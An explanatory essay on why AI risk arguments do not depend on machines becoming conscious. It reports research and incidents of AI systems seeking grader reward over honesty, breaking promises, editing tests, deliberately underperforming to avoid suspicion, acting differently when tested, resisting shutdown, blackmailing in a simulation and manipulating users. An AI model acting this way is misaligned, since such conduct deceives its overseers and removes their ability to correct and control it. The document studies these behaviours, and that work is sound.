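A single incident can't show whether a model generally pursues scores. A model trying to get a high score from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training, behaves exactly like a model trying to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues, who work at the safety organization Apollo Research and at OpenAI, found a way to distinguish the two by changing what a model believed about the grader and checking whether its behavior changed to match. A "belief" here is information that affects what the model does, whether or not the model experiences anything.

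The researchers used a language model to write thousands of fictional documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. They then trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions of these documents. In one version, for example, the grader rewarded code with single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, while the other version reversed these preferences. A model that follows the grader's preference should use single quotation marks after training on the first version and double ones after training on the second, and a model that follows the leadership's preference should do the opposite. The researchers chose matters of style because neither option is better.

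The researchers tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that rewarded capabilities and included no safety training. They used documents that set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. On average, the model increasingly sided with the grader in all three conflicts as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other.

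The second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then it was given a programming task that it could finish only by using the tool. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
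|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was much more sensitive to what it believed about the grader, and a second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result. The late snapshot had been breaking promises at about the same rate before it saw any of the documents, so the 87 percent isn't evidence that they taught it to. Its behavior changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, so its honesty seems to have depended on whether honesty was rewarded.

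*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same researchers, gives a small example of the tendency. A user asked a late snapshot of the model for a random odd number, and it answered 4 after a stray block of data suggested that a grader was rewarding even numbers.

The researchers also tested two models that another organization, Redwood Research, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. In one of them, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points on one matter of style, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned the cheating, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests.

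This is good evidence for the second step of the argument, at least for models without safety training. It comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the trend was weaker on some of those tasks. The experiment also didn't test whether a model would resist correction. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses a related gap with a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Traits can spread this way gradually, without a sudden awakening like Skynet's at 2:14 a.m.

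*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarizes an interview in which Christiano said that better graders would help with the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. On the fourth step, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that Christiano expects a system resisting control to recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.

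### Where awareness does matter

The argument does involve awareness, but of a different kind from the one Skynet acquires. In *AI Awareness*, a review of research on the subject, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) define awareness as an AI system's capacity to represent and reason about its own states, abilities and surroundings. Studies of implicit learning suggest that people can take in information without being conscious of it, so even in people, awareness in this sense can occur without consciousness. Li and colleagues call AI awareness a double-edged sword because it improves reasoning but can also make a system harder to control.

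Situational awareness matters most here, especially a model's ability to recognize a test. Suppose the planner can tell when it is being tested, and researchers will change its goal if they see it block the switch. During the test, it has a reason to leave the switch alone. In ordinary use that reason is gone, and it compares 0.80 with 0.99 again. In 2012, Bostrom warned more generally that a system might cooperate only as long as cooperation served its goal.

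Situational awareness can help a model pursue an aim it already has without getting caught. It doesn't have to give the model a new motive, the way self-awareness gives Skynet one. OpenAI and Apollo Research define "scheming" as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda." OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports behavior consistent with scheming in controlled tests of leading models.

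Christiano told his audience in Toronto that AI systems can already notice when someone is testing them and adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for. Højmark and colleagues ran into this when they told models directly what graders and users preferred. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because the graders would reward that. The researchers used fictional documents partly to avoid this problem, but they aren't sure the method will keep working, since a more capable model might recognize that someone had implanted its beliefs.

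Anthropic documented a case in which its model Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." In another Claude model, Anthropic's monitoring of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned grading. OpenAI researchers use "metagaming," a term from tabletop games, for this kind of reasoning, in which a model considers oversight outside the scenario it has been given.

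### Whether consciousness could change the risk

A minority of writers think that consciousness itself could affect how dangerous an AI is. One example is the paper on "qualiaphobic" networks, in which an AI believes it is a utility monster. The neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen considers the question more generally in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025) and sides with the majority on the main point. He argues that a system's intelligence, not its consciousness, predicts how great a threat it could pose. In his view, people who assume that a conscious AI would be dangerous are confusing consciousness with intelligence.

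VanRullen allows that consciousness could raise or lower the risk in some cases. It might lower the risk by helping to align an AI system with human values. For instance, a machine that knew pain firsthand might be more inclined to avoid causing it, though people know pain firsthand and still sometimes cause it.

Consciousness might also turn out to be necessary for certain abilities or levels of intelligence. A machine would then have to become conscious before it could cause a catastrophe, and an awakening would be a warning sign. But the machine would be more dangerous because of its new abilities, as in the first step of the argument, and it would still need a goal that conflicted with what people wanted.

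## Dismissing AI catastrophe as Terminator fantasy

Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019) is a short opinion piece by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist. They trace the fear of an AI takeover to characters like HAL and Skynet and say it reflects a misunderstanding of AI. Other skeptics make the same comparison, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Someone who calls AI catastrophe a Terminator fantasy may be making any of four arguments:

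- People fear AI because of films, so we can discount the fear.
- The drives to survive and dominate come from evolution, and machines didn't evolve.
- Something that isn't alive or conscious can't want anything.
- Talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI is already doing.

A person could accept the last of these and still think the danger is real.

The first is the most obvious reading of the label, but it seems to be rare among people who discuss AI risk at length. *Why They Disagree* analyzes what guests said on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview program that many AI researchers and executives have appeared on. A September 2026 revision sorts the guests' reasoning about extinction and similar risks into types. The optimistic side has 101 chains of reasoning, and these are some of them:

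| What optimistic guests argued | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing suggests that superintelligence is coming soon | 10 | 10 |
| The danger is human misuse, because AI has no will of its own | 8 | 8 |
| AI didn't evolve, so it lacks the drives that would make it a threat | 6 | 5 |
| Fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions and crowds out real concerns | 4 | 4 |
| Fiction and culture have taught people to fear a robot takeover | 2 | 2 |

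Guests blame fiction in only two of the 101 chains. The most common objection is about timing. Language models did most of the sorting, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. The guests also had hours to explain themselves, and people writing headlines or social media posts may well blame films more often.

### Fear that comes from films

The two guests who blamed fiction argued that people have learned from a century of stories to see a robot takeover as the logical next step, and that they overestimate how intelligent robots are. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the vivid thought experiments in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make it easy to talk about advanced AI going wrong, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

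Where a belief comes from doesn't settle whether it is true. Suppose a man buys a carbon monoxide alarm because a character in a soap opera died of poisoning. His boiler may still be leaking, even though the soap opera is poor evidence that it is.

The critics are right that fear of AI isn't evidence of danger if people would fear AI just as much when it was safe. A poll showing widespread alarm is therefore weak evidence of a threat, and so are researchers' gut feelings, since researchers grew up watching films like The Terminator too. An argument whose steps anyone can check doesn't have this problem. For example, a planning program that scores higher by blocking its off switch will block it, whether or not its makers fear AI.

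To reject that kind of argument, a critic has to find the step that fails. El Louadi (2025) takes this approach in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a response to two prominent 2025 publications that predict disaster. He examines each step in their shared reasoning, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment.

Anyone who discounts films as evidence about AI also has to discount the comforting ones. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the real world gets in the way of many digital apocalypses. His examples include Dave disabling HAL with a screwdriver when it "gets uppity". But that scene is from a film, and Dave succeeds partly because audiences like to see the hero win.

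### Drives that machines never evolved

Zador and LeCun's main argument, drawn from biology, is that intelligence helps an animal reach its goals but doesn't supply them. People want to survive and to dominate one another because natural selection favored ancestors who did, and AI systems have no such ancestors. Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which make an animal better at fighting but don't give it the urge to fight. They also point out that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates, so they suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

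Pinker had made a similar argument some years earlier. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes his complaint that takeover stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In the Popular Science article, he says the fear makes about as much sense as worrying that jet planes will one day swoop down and seize our cattle because they can outfly eagles.

This argument works well against the awakening story, in which a machine becomes intelligent and then, for no stated reason, wants power. It works less well against Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. He uses instrumental convergence to explain why a machine with no survival instinct might still have a reason to stay switched on.

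When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, several people made this point to him. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. Stuart Russell brought up his coffee-fetching robot, this time with a button that disables the person who might switch it off, and said that pressing the button would be part of the robot's best plan. He stressed that nobody had given the robot any hatred or desire for power.

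LeCun said he understood the argument. He thought it applied only in a fantasy world where people are smart enough to build superintelligent machines but "ridiculously stupid" about the objectives they give them. He offered five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself.
2. Only a very stupid designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
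3. A competent designer would include a way to add new terms to the goal if the machine misbehaved.
4. Even a superintelligent machine is open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing resources.

The first reply is correct about short tasks, as Bostrom also concedes. But it doesn't apply before the coffee arrives, or to a job that has no end, such as running a company. The fourth and fifth replies describe real defenses. But Yoshua Bengio, who tried to summarize both sides, inferred from one of Russell's remarks that the defending machines, which would be armed, could also end up with the wrong goals.

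Most of the argument was about the second and third replies. When the IBM researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that don't share our values, Russell answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time." LeCun had mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of a company noticing bad side effects and correcting them.

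Both descriptions of Facebook seem fair. The two men disagreed about whether people would get the same chance to correct a much more capable system. Bengio worried that they might not, because as systems gain power, mistakes do more harm and people get less warning.

He also suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If failure meant human extinction, a 0.1 percent chance of it would mean about eight million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. So someone could share almost all of LeCun's optimism and still want a good deal of safety research.

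Zador objected that killing people would rarely be a robot's best plan. A robot of limited power would risk retaliation, and an all-powerful one could protect itself more gently, for instance by putting a force field around its off switch. This is a reasonable objection to stories that end in a massacre, but Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a machine that nobody can ever switch off. If such a machine ran anything important, people would have permanently lost control without anyone being killed.

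LeCun also said that "essentially no AI system today is autonomous". He explained that systems learned their task in advance and could not depart from it when carrying it out. He said nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for reaching a goal in the real world, and he thought people were "arguing about the sex of angels" until someone did.

This was a fair description of most AI in 2019, but it is no longer accurate. The Claude agent that Christiano described found its own ways around a human who blocked its work, so by LeCun's test the argument is now worth having.

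Pinker's article has aged in a similar way. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build AGI, and that no program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". Several companies now say they aim to build AGI. No AI has taken over a lab, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

Pinker's more lasting objection is that the paperclip scenario is self-contradictory. It requires an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter yet so "imbecilic" that it misunderstands a simple request. He argues that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so a truly intelligent system would understand the request.

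It probably would understand what people want, and today's language models are good at this, but a system can understand without acting on it. In the promise-keeping experiment on o3, a late snapshot without safety training usually broke its promise when its grader rewarded finishing the task, although it had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty.

### Goals that come with an off switch

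The philosopher Maarten Boudry has written a fuller version of the evolutionary argument for the website Human Progress. He opens with HAL's death scene and then directly disputes instrumental convergence, which Zador and LeCun's article doesn't do. He thinks the argument for instrumental convergence relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal".

An animal's goals persist across situations because its genes' survival depends on them, whereas a chess program's goal applies to one game, or even one move. Boudry observes that no chess program resists being turned off just before checkmate, even though this prevents it from winning. He proposes that designers give every AI system conditional, time-limited goals, which it pursues only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. Designers might also add a rule that sets the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

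The chess example usefully narrows the argument. A chess program chooses only among chess moves. It has no information about its plug and no way to protect it, so instrumental convergence is no reason to expect it to resist being turned off. The argument applies to systems that have information about their own shutdown and can affect it. An agent that reads a company's email and runs commands on its servers may be one.

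The zero-reward rule would also help if the system estimated a high enough chance of being caught. The planner that faced a 20 percent chance of shutdown would obey the rule if it put that chance above about 19 percent. Below that, it would do better by blocking the switch. A system that can tell when nobody is watching could obey during tests and block the switch later.

A larger difficulty is that developers shape a language model by rewarding its behavior, so they can't simply write such a goal into it. Boudry says it would "obviously be foolish" to design an AI that resists its own maker, but those who worry about AI mostly expect developers to produce one by accident. *Why They Disagree* finds throughout its podcast interviews that optimists tend to treat AI as something people design, while pessimists treat it as something that emerges from a process nobody fully controls.

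Boudry writes that today's language models "remain completely indifferent to being interrupted or shut down", a claim that can be checked against evidence. A few paragraphs later he describes a simulation in which Claude, playing an email agent, threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he canceled the plan to replace it. EA Crux Project's *Instrumental Convergence*, an unsigned summary of other people's research, also lists a shutdown-resistance rate above 90 percent for the model Grok 4 and reports that o3 sabotaged shutdown mechanisms. Such figures depend heavily on how researchers set up each test. Still, the claim is false if "indifferent" describes how models behave. It may well be true of what they feel, but that wouldn't tell us whether they will resist shutdown.

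Boudry explains the blackmail as role-play. He argues that the scenario pointed toward blackmail at every turn and that the model continued the story as its training data suggested. But he says role-play can have the same effects as real deception, so nobody should give today's agents unrestricted access to their email and bank account.

He also concedes that if AI systems copied themselves in the wild and competed, selection would favor the ones that were hard to switch off, so he thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating AI. He thinks today's AI development is much closer to breeding domestic animals, with people choosing the traits they like. That seems broadly right, but the traits breeders select for aren't always the ones they wanted. Similarly, training that rewards high scores may produce a system that is good at getting high scores but not necessarily at what the scores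 were meant to measure.

### Machines that aren't alive

The third, stronger argument is that a machine could not want anything at all. The best-known version comes from a June 2023 essay by the investor Marc Andreessen. In a passage quoted in Fudzilla's *AI does not want to kill you claims venture capitalist* (2023), he wrote that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive", and that it won't come alive any more than your toaster will.

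Andreessen's firm has kept promoting this view. *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), posted on August 22, discusses why AI "is best understood as code". On January 5, 2026, the firm re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (a16z, 2023) and wrote in the description that "fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced". Calling AI code is accurate but can mislead, because it suggests that a programmer wrote down what the system will do, whereas nobody wrote an instruction that made o3 side with its grader.

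The philosopher John Searle made the argument more carefully in 2014, when he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the *New York Review of Books*. Searle had long held that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. He accepted that people could program robots to kill, but he dismissed the idea that computers might set out to destroy us because of their own beliefs and desires. He argued that computers have no psychology, though we build them to behave as if they did.

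A machine could be dangerous even if Searle was right that it has no desires. A homing torpedo has none, but it turns when the ship turns and is still a danger to the crew. The argument for AI danger depends on machines being goal-directed, and the "as if" behavior that Searle granted is enough for that.

The strongest recent version of the argument draws on biology. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026) examines a story Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server because it "really doesn't want to be shut down." The article points out that the researchers had told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs. Hinton, when asked whether Claude has a survival instinct, replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realize it must survive to achieve the goals people gave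 it.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, thinks this is backwards. He works in the enactive approach, which explains thinking by starting from how living things keep themselves alive. A cell constantly rebuilds itself. It has to let in food and energy while keeping itself separate from its surroundings, and it dies if it gets the balance wrong. So things can be good or bad for the cell, and on this view all caring begins there. A language model has no such stake, because nothing it says affects whether it holds together.

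Di Paolo imagines a robot that has to manage itself all the time, because its skills fade when it doesn't use them and using them makes it overheat. Given a task, it might ask whether the job could wait until tomorrow. Survival would have to be its core goal, with our goals second, and it would probably be a poor assistant. Di Paolo used to warn his students that they couldn't send a truly autonomous robot to Mars, because it would say the trip was too risky.

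This is a serious theory of what it takes to care about something, and it counts against Hinton's more dramatic statements. He also said that chatbots "want to survive like we do", which neither his subgoal argument nor the test he described supports. But the subgoal argument applies even to a machine that doesn't care about its existence, as long as it works out that being switched off would stop it from finishing a task and acts accordingly. Unlike Di Paolo's robot, which protects itself because it has something to lose, Hinton's agent would protect itself so that it could finish the task, just as it would charge its battery.

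Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raises a different objection in the same article. If you ask a person for a cup of coffee, she says, they don't try to acquire all the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop them, so why assume that an intelligent machine would? This is a good argument against treating ruthless pursuit of a goal as part of what intelligence means.

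But people hold back partly because they care about many things besides the coffee, and partly because other people would stop them. A machine might have neither restraint. That depends on its training and how much power it has, so the way people behave when they want coffee doesn't settle the question.

Mitchell also cites the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who says it is really large corporations that pursue a single goal regardless of the consequences. She takes this as a sign that people model their AI fantasies on capitalism. The example is awkward for anyone who thinks only living things can pursue goals, because a corporation has no body or feelings. Russell used the same comparison against LeCun, arguing that fossil-fuel companies did enormous damage in pursuit of profit although nobody designed them to threaten humanity. The comparison is imperfect because corporations consist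 of people with their own desires.

Mitchell doesn't think today's systems have a will to survive, and the Quanta article concludes that there is no reason to fear that AIs will develop one and turn on us, unless we tell them to. But she says the effects could be catastrophic if people let these systems loose with access to their bank accounts, "even if they're just role-playing". Boudry gives almost the same warning, and both reject the idea that these systems want anything.

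### Attention to present harms

The last argument can be right even if the danger is real. Zador and LeCun wrote that worry about the Terminator distracts people from job losses and the use of AI in weapons. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this statement. Britain's House of Lords has also said that apocalyptic fears are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, but the Lords added that nobody can rule out a catastrophe.

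An essay in the magazine Undark rates the risk of "Skynet" as low and asks why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the calls to worry about it. It suggests that warning about a hypothetical threat may cost them much less than dealing with the harm their products already do. Andreessen also accuses big technology companies of promoting fears of doom for profit, though he wants less regulation. These suspicions may be justified and are a good reason to check what companies say, but a company can also profit from a true warning.

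The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in the *Washington Post* in 2021 that AI is already causing harm, and called its effect on employment the most ominous. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*. He summarized the article's main flaw as "AI Is Dangerous Now, So It Can’t Be Dangerous Later" (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2021, an audio version of his blog). Alexander argued that supporting one concern doesn't require belittling the other, but admitted that he tends to belittle research on present-day AI risks. His admission suggests that critics aren't only imagining a rivalry between the two concerns.

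Researchers can test whether talk of catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, except for a control group, which read nothing. Each group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines as the *New York Times* might have written them.

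Everyone then rated the risks. The table shows the effect of reading about existential threats on the ratings. The first two rows use a 1-to-5 scale, and the others use a 1-to-10 scale.

| What people rated | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (February 2024) | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 (February 2024) | +0.12 |
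| Likelihood of immediate harm | +0.36 (May 2024) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happens | −0.42 (May 2024) | +0.11 |

If the headlines were a distraction, the last three rows should be negative, but only one number is. That effect narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it disappeared when they repeated the measurement with 4,800 new participants. The rise in the first row held up on this scale but was weaker on a 10-point one. Whichever headlines they had read, people rated AI as more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

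This is good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't push the other out of people's minds, at least for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings and a newspaper has only one front page. Critics such as the *Nature* editors were largely worried about institutional attention, which a survey of the public can't measure.

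The critics also have a point about what engages the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centered on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, while concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* considers extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, and adds that work on present problems can also reduce that risk. If so, the two camps could often support the same research without resolving their disagreement.

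Acemoglu seems to have tired of the argument. Lichtenberg interviewed him for *Fortune* in August (*Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same*, 2026). Acemoglu still worries most about jobs and doubts that liberal democracy could survive if more than half the population lost theirs. But he said that anyone who still dismisses AI as a "stochastic parrot", a machine that only strings together plausible words, must have their head in the sand. He also complained that people escalate everything in the AI debate because that gets attention.

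## When a chatbot's words are reported as self-awareness

Journalists sometimes tell the awakening story about a real machine, usually starting from something a chatbot wrote. Someone asks the chatbot about its feelings or whether it wants to be free, and it replies in the style of the texts it learned from, which include plenty of science fiction. Reporters or social media users then quote the most striking lines without the questions that led to them, and headline writers ask whether the machine has come alive.

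A chatbot can describe itself as self-aware because of how a question is worded. Shardlow and Przybyła (2022), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, explain that a language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. The program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The question is part of that text, so it affects which answers are likely. Google's researchers had shown this with their own chatbot, LaMDA, which would answer as Mount Everest after a suitable opening line.

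### Facebook's negotiating bots

The earliest of four well-known cases dates from 2017, when Facebook researchers trained pairs of chatbots to bargain over a few books, hats and balls. Nobody asked the chatbots about themselves. The researchers had not rewarded the chatbots for keeping to proper English, and some exchanges drifted into repetition such as "balls have zero to me to me to me".

The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language* (2017) collected the headlines that followed, including "Stopping a Skynet scenario before it begins" and "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". The second is very close to Schwarzenegger's account of how Skynet's operators reacted. In Britain, the Sun asked whether machines were taking over, according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots*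 (2017), and an Australian television channel called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency".

Facebook's researchers did not end the bots' chats in a panic. The Independent quoted one of them, Mike Lewis, who said the team ended the chats because "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own* (Sneha, 2017) reported his colleague Dhruv Batra's explanation that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots to use English.

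The Independent also reported a more interesting result that was missing from the headlines. The bots learned to pretend to want an item so that giving it up later would look like a sacrifice. This mild deception emerged because it helped them get a better deal. It is more relevant to the argument for AI danger than the garbled English is, and it doesn't require the bots to feel anything.

### LaMDA and the Google engineer

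In June 2022, the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it could have feelings. He had made his case in an internal memo, *Is LaMDA Sentient* (Lemoine, 2022), which is mostly an interview that he and an unnamed collaborator conducted with LaMDA.

Near the start, Lemoine told LaMDA he was "generally assuming" that it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. "Absolutely," it answered. "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." When he asked what it was afraid of, it described "a very deep fear of being turned off". He asked whether that would be something like death, and LaMDA said it would be "exactly like death".

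The collaborator also supplied an awakening story by telling LaMDA that it resembled Johnny 5, the robot in the 1986 film *Short Circuit* who becomes conscious after lightning strikes him. They described his curiosity and his struggle to convince people that he is sentient. LaMDA replied, "That sounds just like me", and later said it needed more of Johnny 5's friends.

Lemoine was open about how he put the interview together. It combines nine conversations from two days in March 2022. He and his collaborator shortened them, changed the order of some exchanges and edited some of their own questions, but they kept LaMDA's wording. He asked LaMDA whether he might just be "projecting or anthropomorphizing". According to the memo, nobody can yet settle whether LaMDA is sentient.

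Other answers in the interview give reason to doubt that LaMDA was self-aware. It said it enjoyed spending time with friends and family and that it meditated every day. When Lemoine said he knew it had never been in a classroom, as it had claimed, LaMDA answered that it was trying to empathize. Its statements about its family and its fear of death came from the same process, so a reader who doesn't believe the first has no better reason to believe the second.

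The *Post*'s reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, and it said no. Lemoine told her afterward that LaMDA had been telling her what she wanted to hear. His explanation is plausible, but it applies equally to what LaMDA told him. In The Stanford Daily's *Is Google’s AI sentient*, the computer scientist Richard Fikes compared LaMDA to an actor who takes on any role people ask for.

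The *Post*'s headline described an engineer who thought the company's AI had "come to life". Some outlets, such as Dazed, printed the leading questions put to LaMDA, but others left them out. Futurism's *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, titled after HAL's most famous line, quoted LaMDA as writing "I need to be seen and accepted" but left out the question the collaborator had just asked, "So you want to be seen?"

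Most of the coverage criticized Lemoine and focused on what sentience is and how to detect it, according to BBC Science Focus' *If a chatbot became sentient we'd need to care for it*. The Daily Beast's *Stop Saying That Google’s AI Is Sentient, You Dupes* was a typical rebuttal. Google suspended Lemoine and then fired him, saying he had broken its confidentiality rules. He said his belief in LaMDA's sentience was religious, because there was no scientific framework for deciding the question.

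### Bing's shadow self

In February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, spent about two hours exchanging messages with a chatbot that Microsoft was testing in its search engine, Bing. He brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of our personality we hide, and encouraged the chatbot to describe what its own would be like. It answered that its shadow self, if it had one, would be tired of the rules and would want to be free, powerful and alive. The *Times* published the transcript under a headline that quoted "I want to be alive" without the "if".

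Roose himself wrote that the chatbot wasn't sentient. He worried that such systems would learn to influence people and persuade them to do harmful things. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and within days limited conversations to five questions each.

Shardlow and Przybyła, who mistakenly attribute the exchange to ChatGPT, treat it as another case of a model following its prompt. That explains the shadow self well, but it is a weaker explanation for why the chatbot later told Roose that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. He hadn't asked for this, and the chatbot kept returning to it when he tried to change the subject. Microsoft presumably didn't intend its search assistant to do this, so it was a small case of misalignment, whether or not the chatbot felt anything.

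### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch, opened on January 28, 2026. Within days, agents were debating their own consciousness, promoting a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it the early stages of the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence advances beyond human understanding.

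Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the new social media site the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 quoted him and dismissed everything about the site as hype. "Takeoff" is jargon for a rapid rise in AI abilities, but BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* gave his phrase as "sci-fi takeover". BGR did tell readers in the rest of the headline to worry about something else, and the article described the site's poor security.

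People contributed to most of this. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an *MIT Technology Review* report explaining that people had to create the agents' accounts and write prompts for how the agents should behave. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media found that a security hole let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist.

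*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) summarizes these findings and also tries to measure human influence from the timing of posts. Agents normally woke on a timer every few hours and decided whether to post, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. A person who tells it to post immediately makes those intervals less regular.

Li divided the standard deviation of the time gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posted exactly every four hours would score 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as signs of an autonomous agent and scores above 1 as signs of human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent appeared autonomous and 54.8 percent human-influenced, with the rest in between.

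Li then looked for the first agent to raise each of six themes that had spread widely. After the security breach, the site went offline for 44 hours and people had to reconnect their agents, so Li compared how common each theme was before and after the outage.

| Theme | Posting times of the first agent to raise it | How many times rarer after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5 |
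| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9 |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5 |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2 |
| Affectionate talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9 |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6 |

No theme clearly began with an autonomous agent, and the site's instructions had suggested the "my human" posts. Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", but the evidence does not support a claim that strong. Irregular timing suggests that a person started an agent, not that the person wrote its words. The first post on a theme is also weak evidence about later ones, and Li counted 14,783 posts and comments about consciousness.

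The shutdown was supposed to confirm the method, but the paper gives incompatible accounts of which agents came back first. In one passage it is the human-operated agents, and in another it is the agents on timers. The safest conclusion is that nobody has shown that the agents came up with any of these themes on their own.

The hostility was also rare. Li found it in 0.43 percent of posts before the shutdown and 0.06 percent afterward. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days and found 21 expressions of pro-human sentiment for every anti-human one. Unlike Li, they describe the religion and other group behavior as spontaneous. They also found that the agents that talked most about consciousness interacted least with others.

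The most worrying finding, which has nothing to do with awakening, is that posts trying to attack or manipulate other agents drew six times as much engagement as ordinary ones. These posts used persuasion much more often than hidden technical commands. An agent with access to its owner's email could do real damage after reading such a post, even if it had never written about its inner life.

### How common such coverage is

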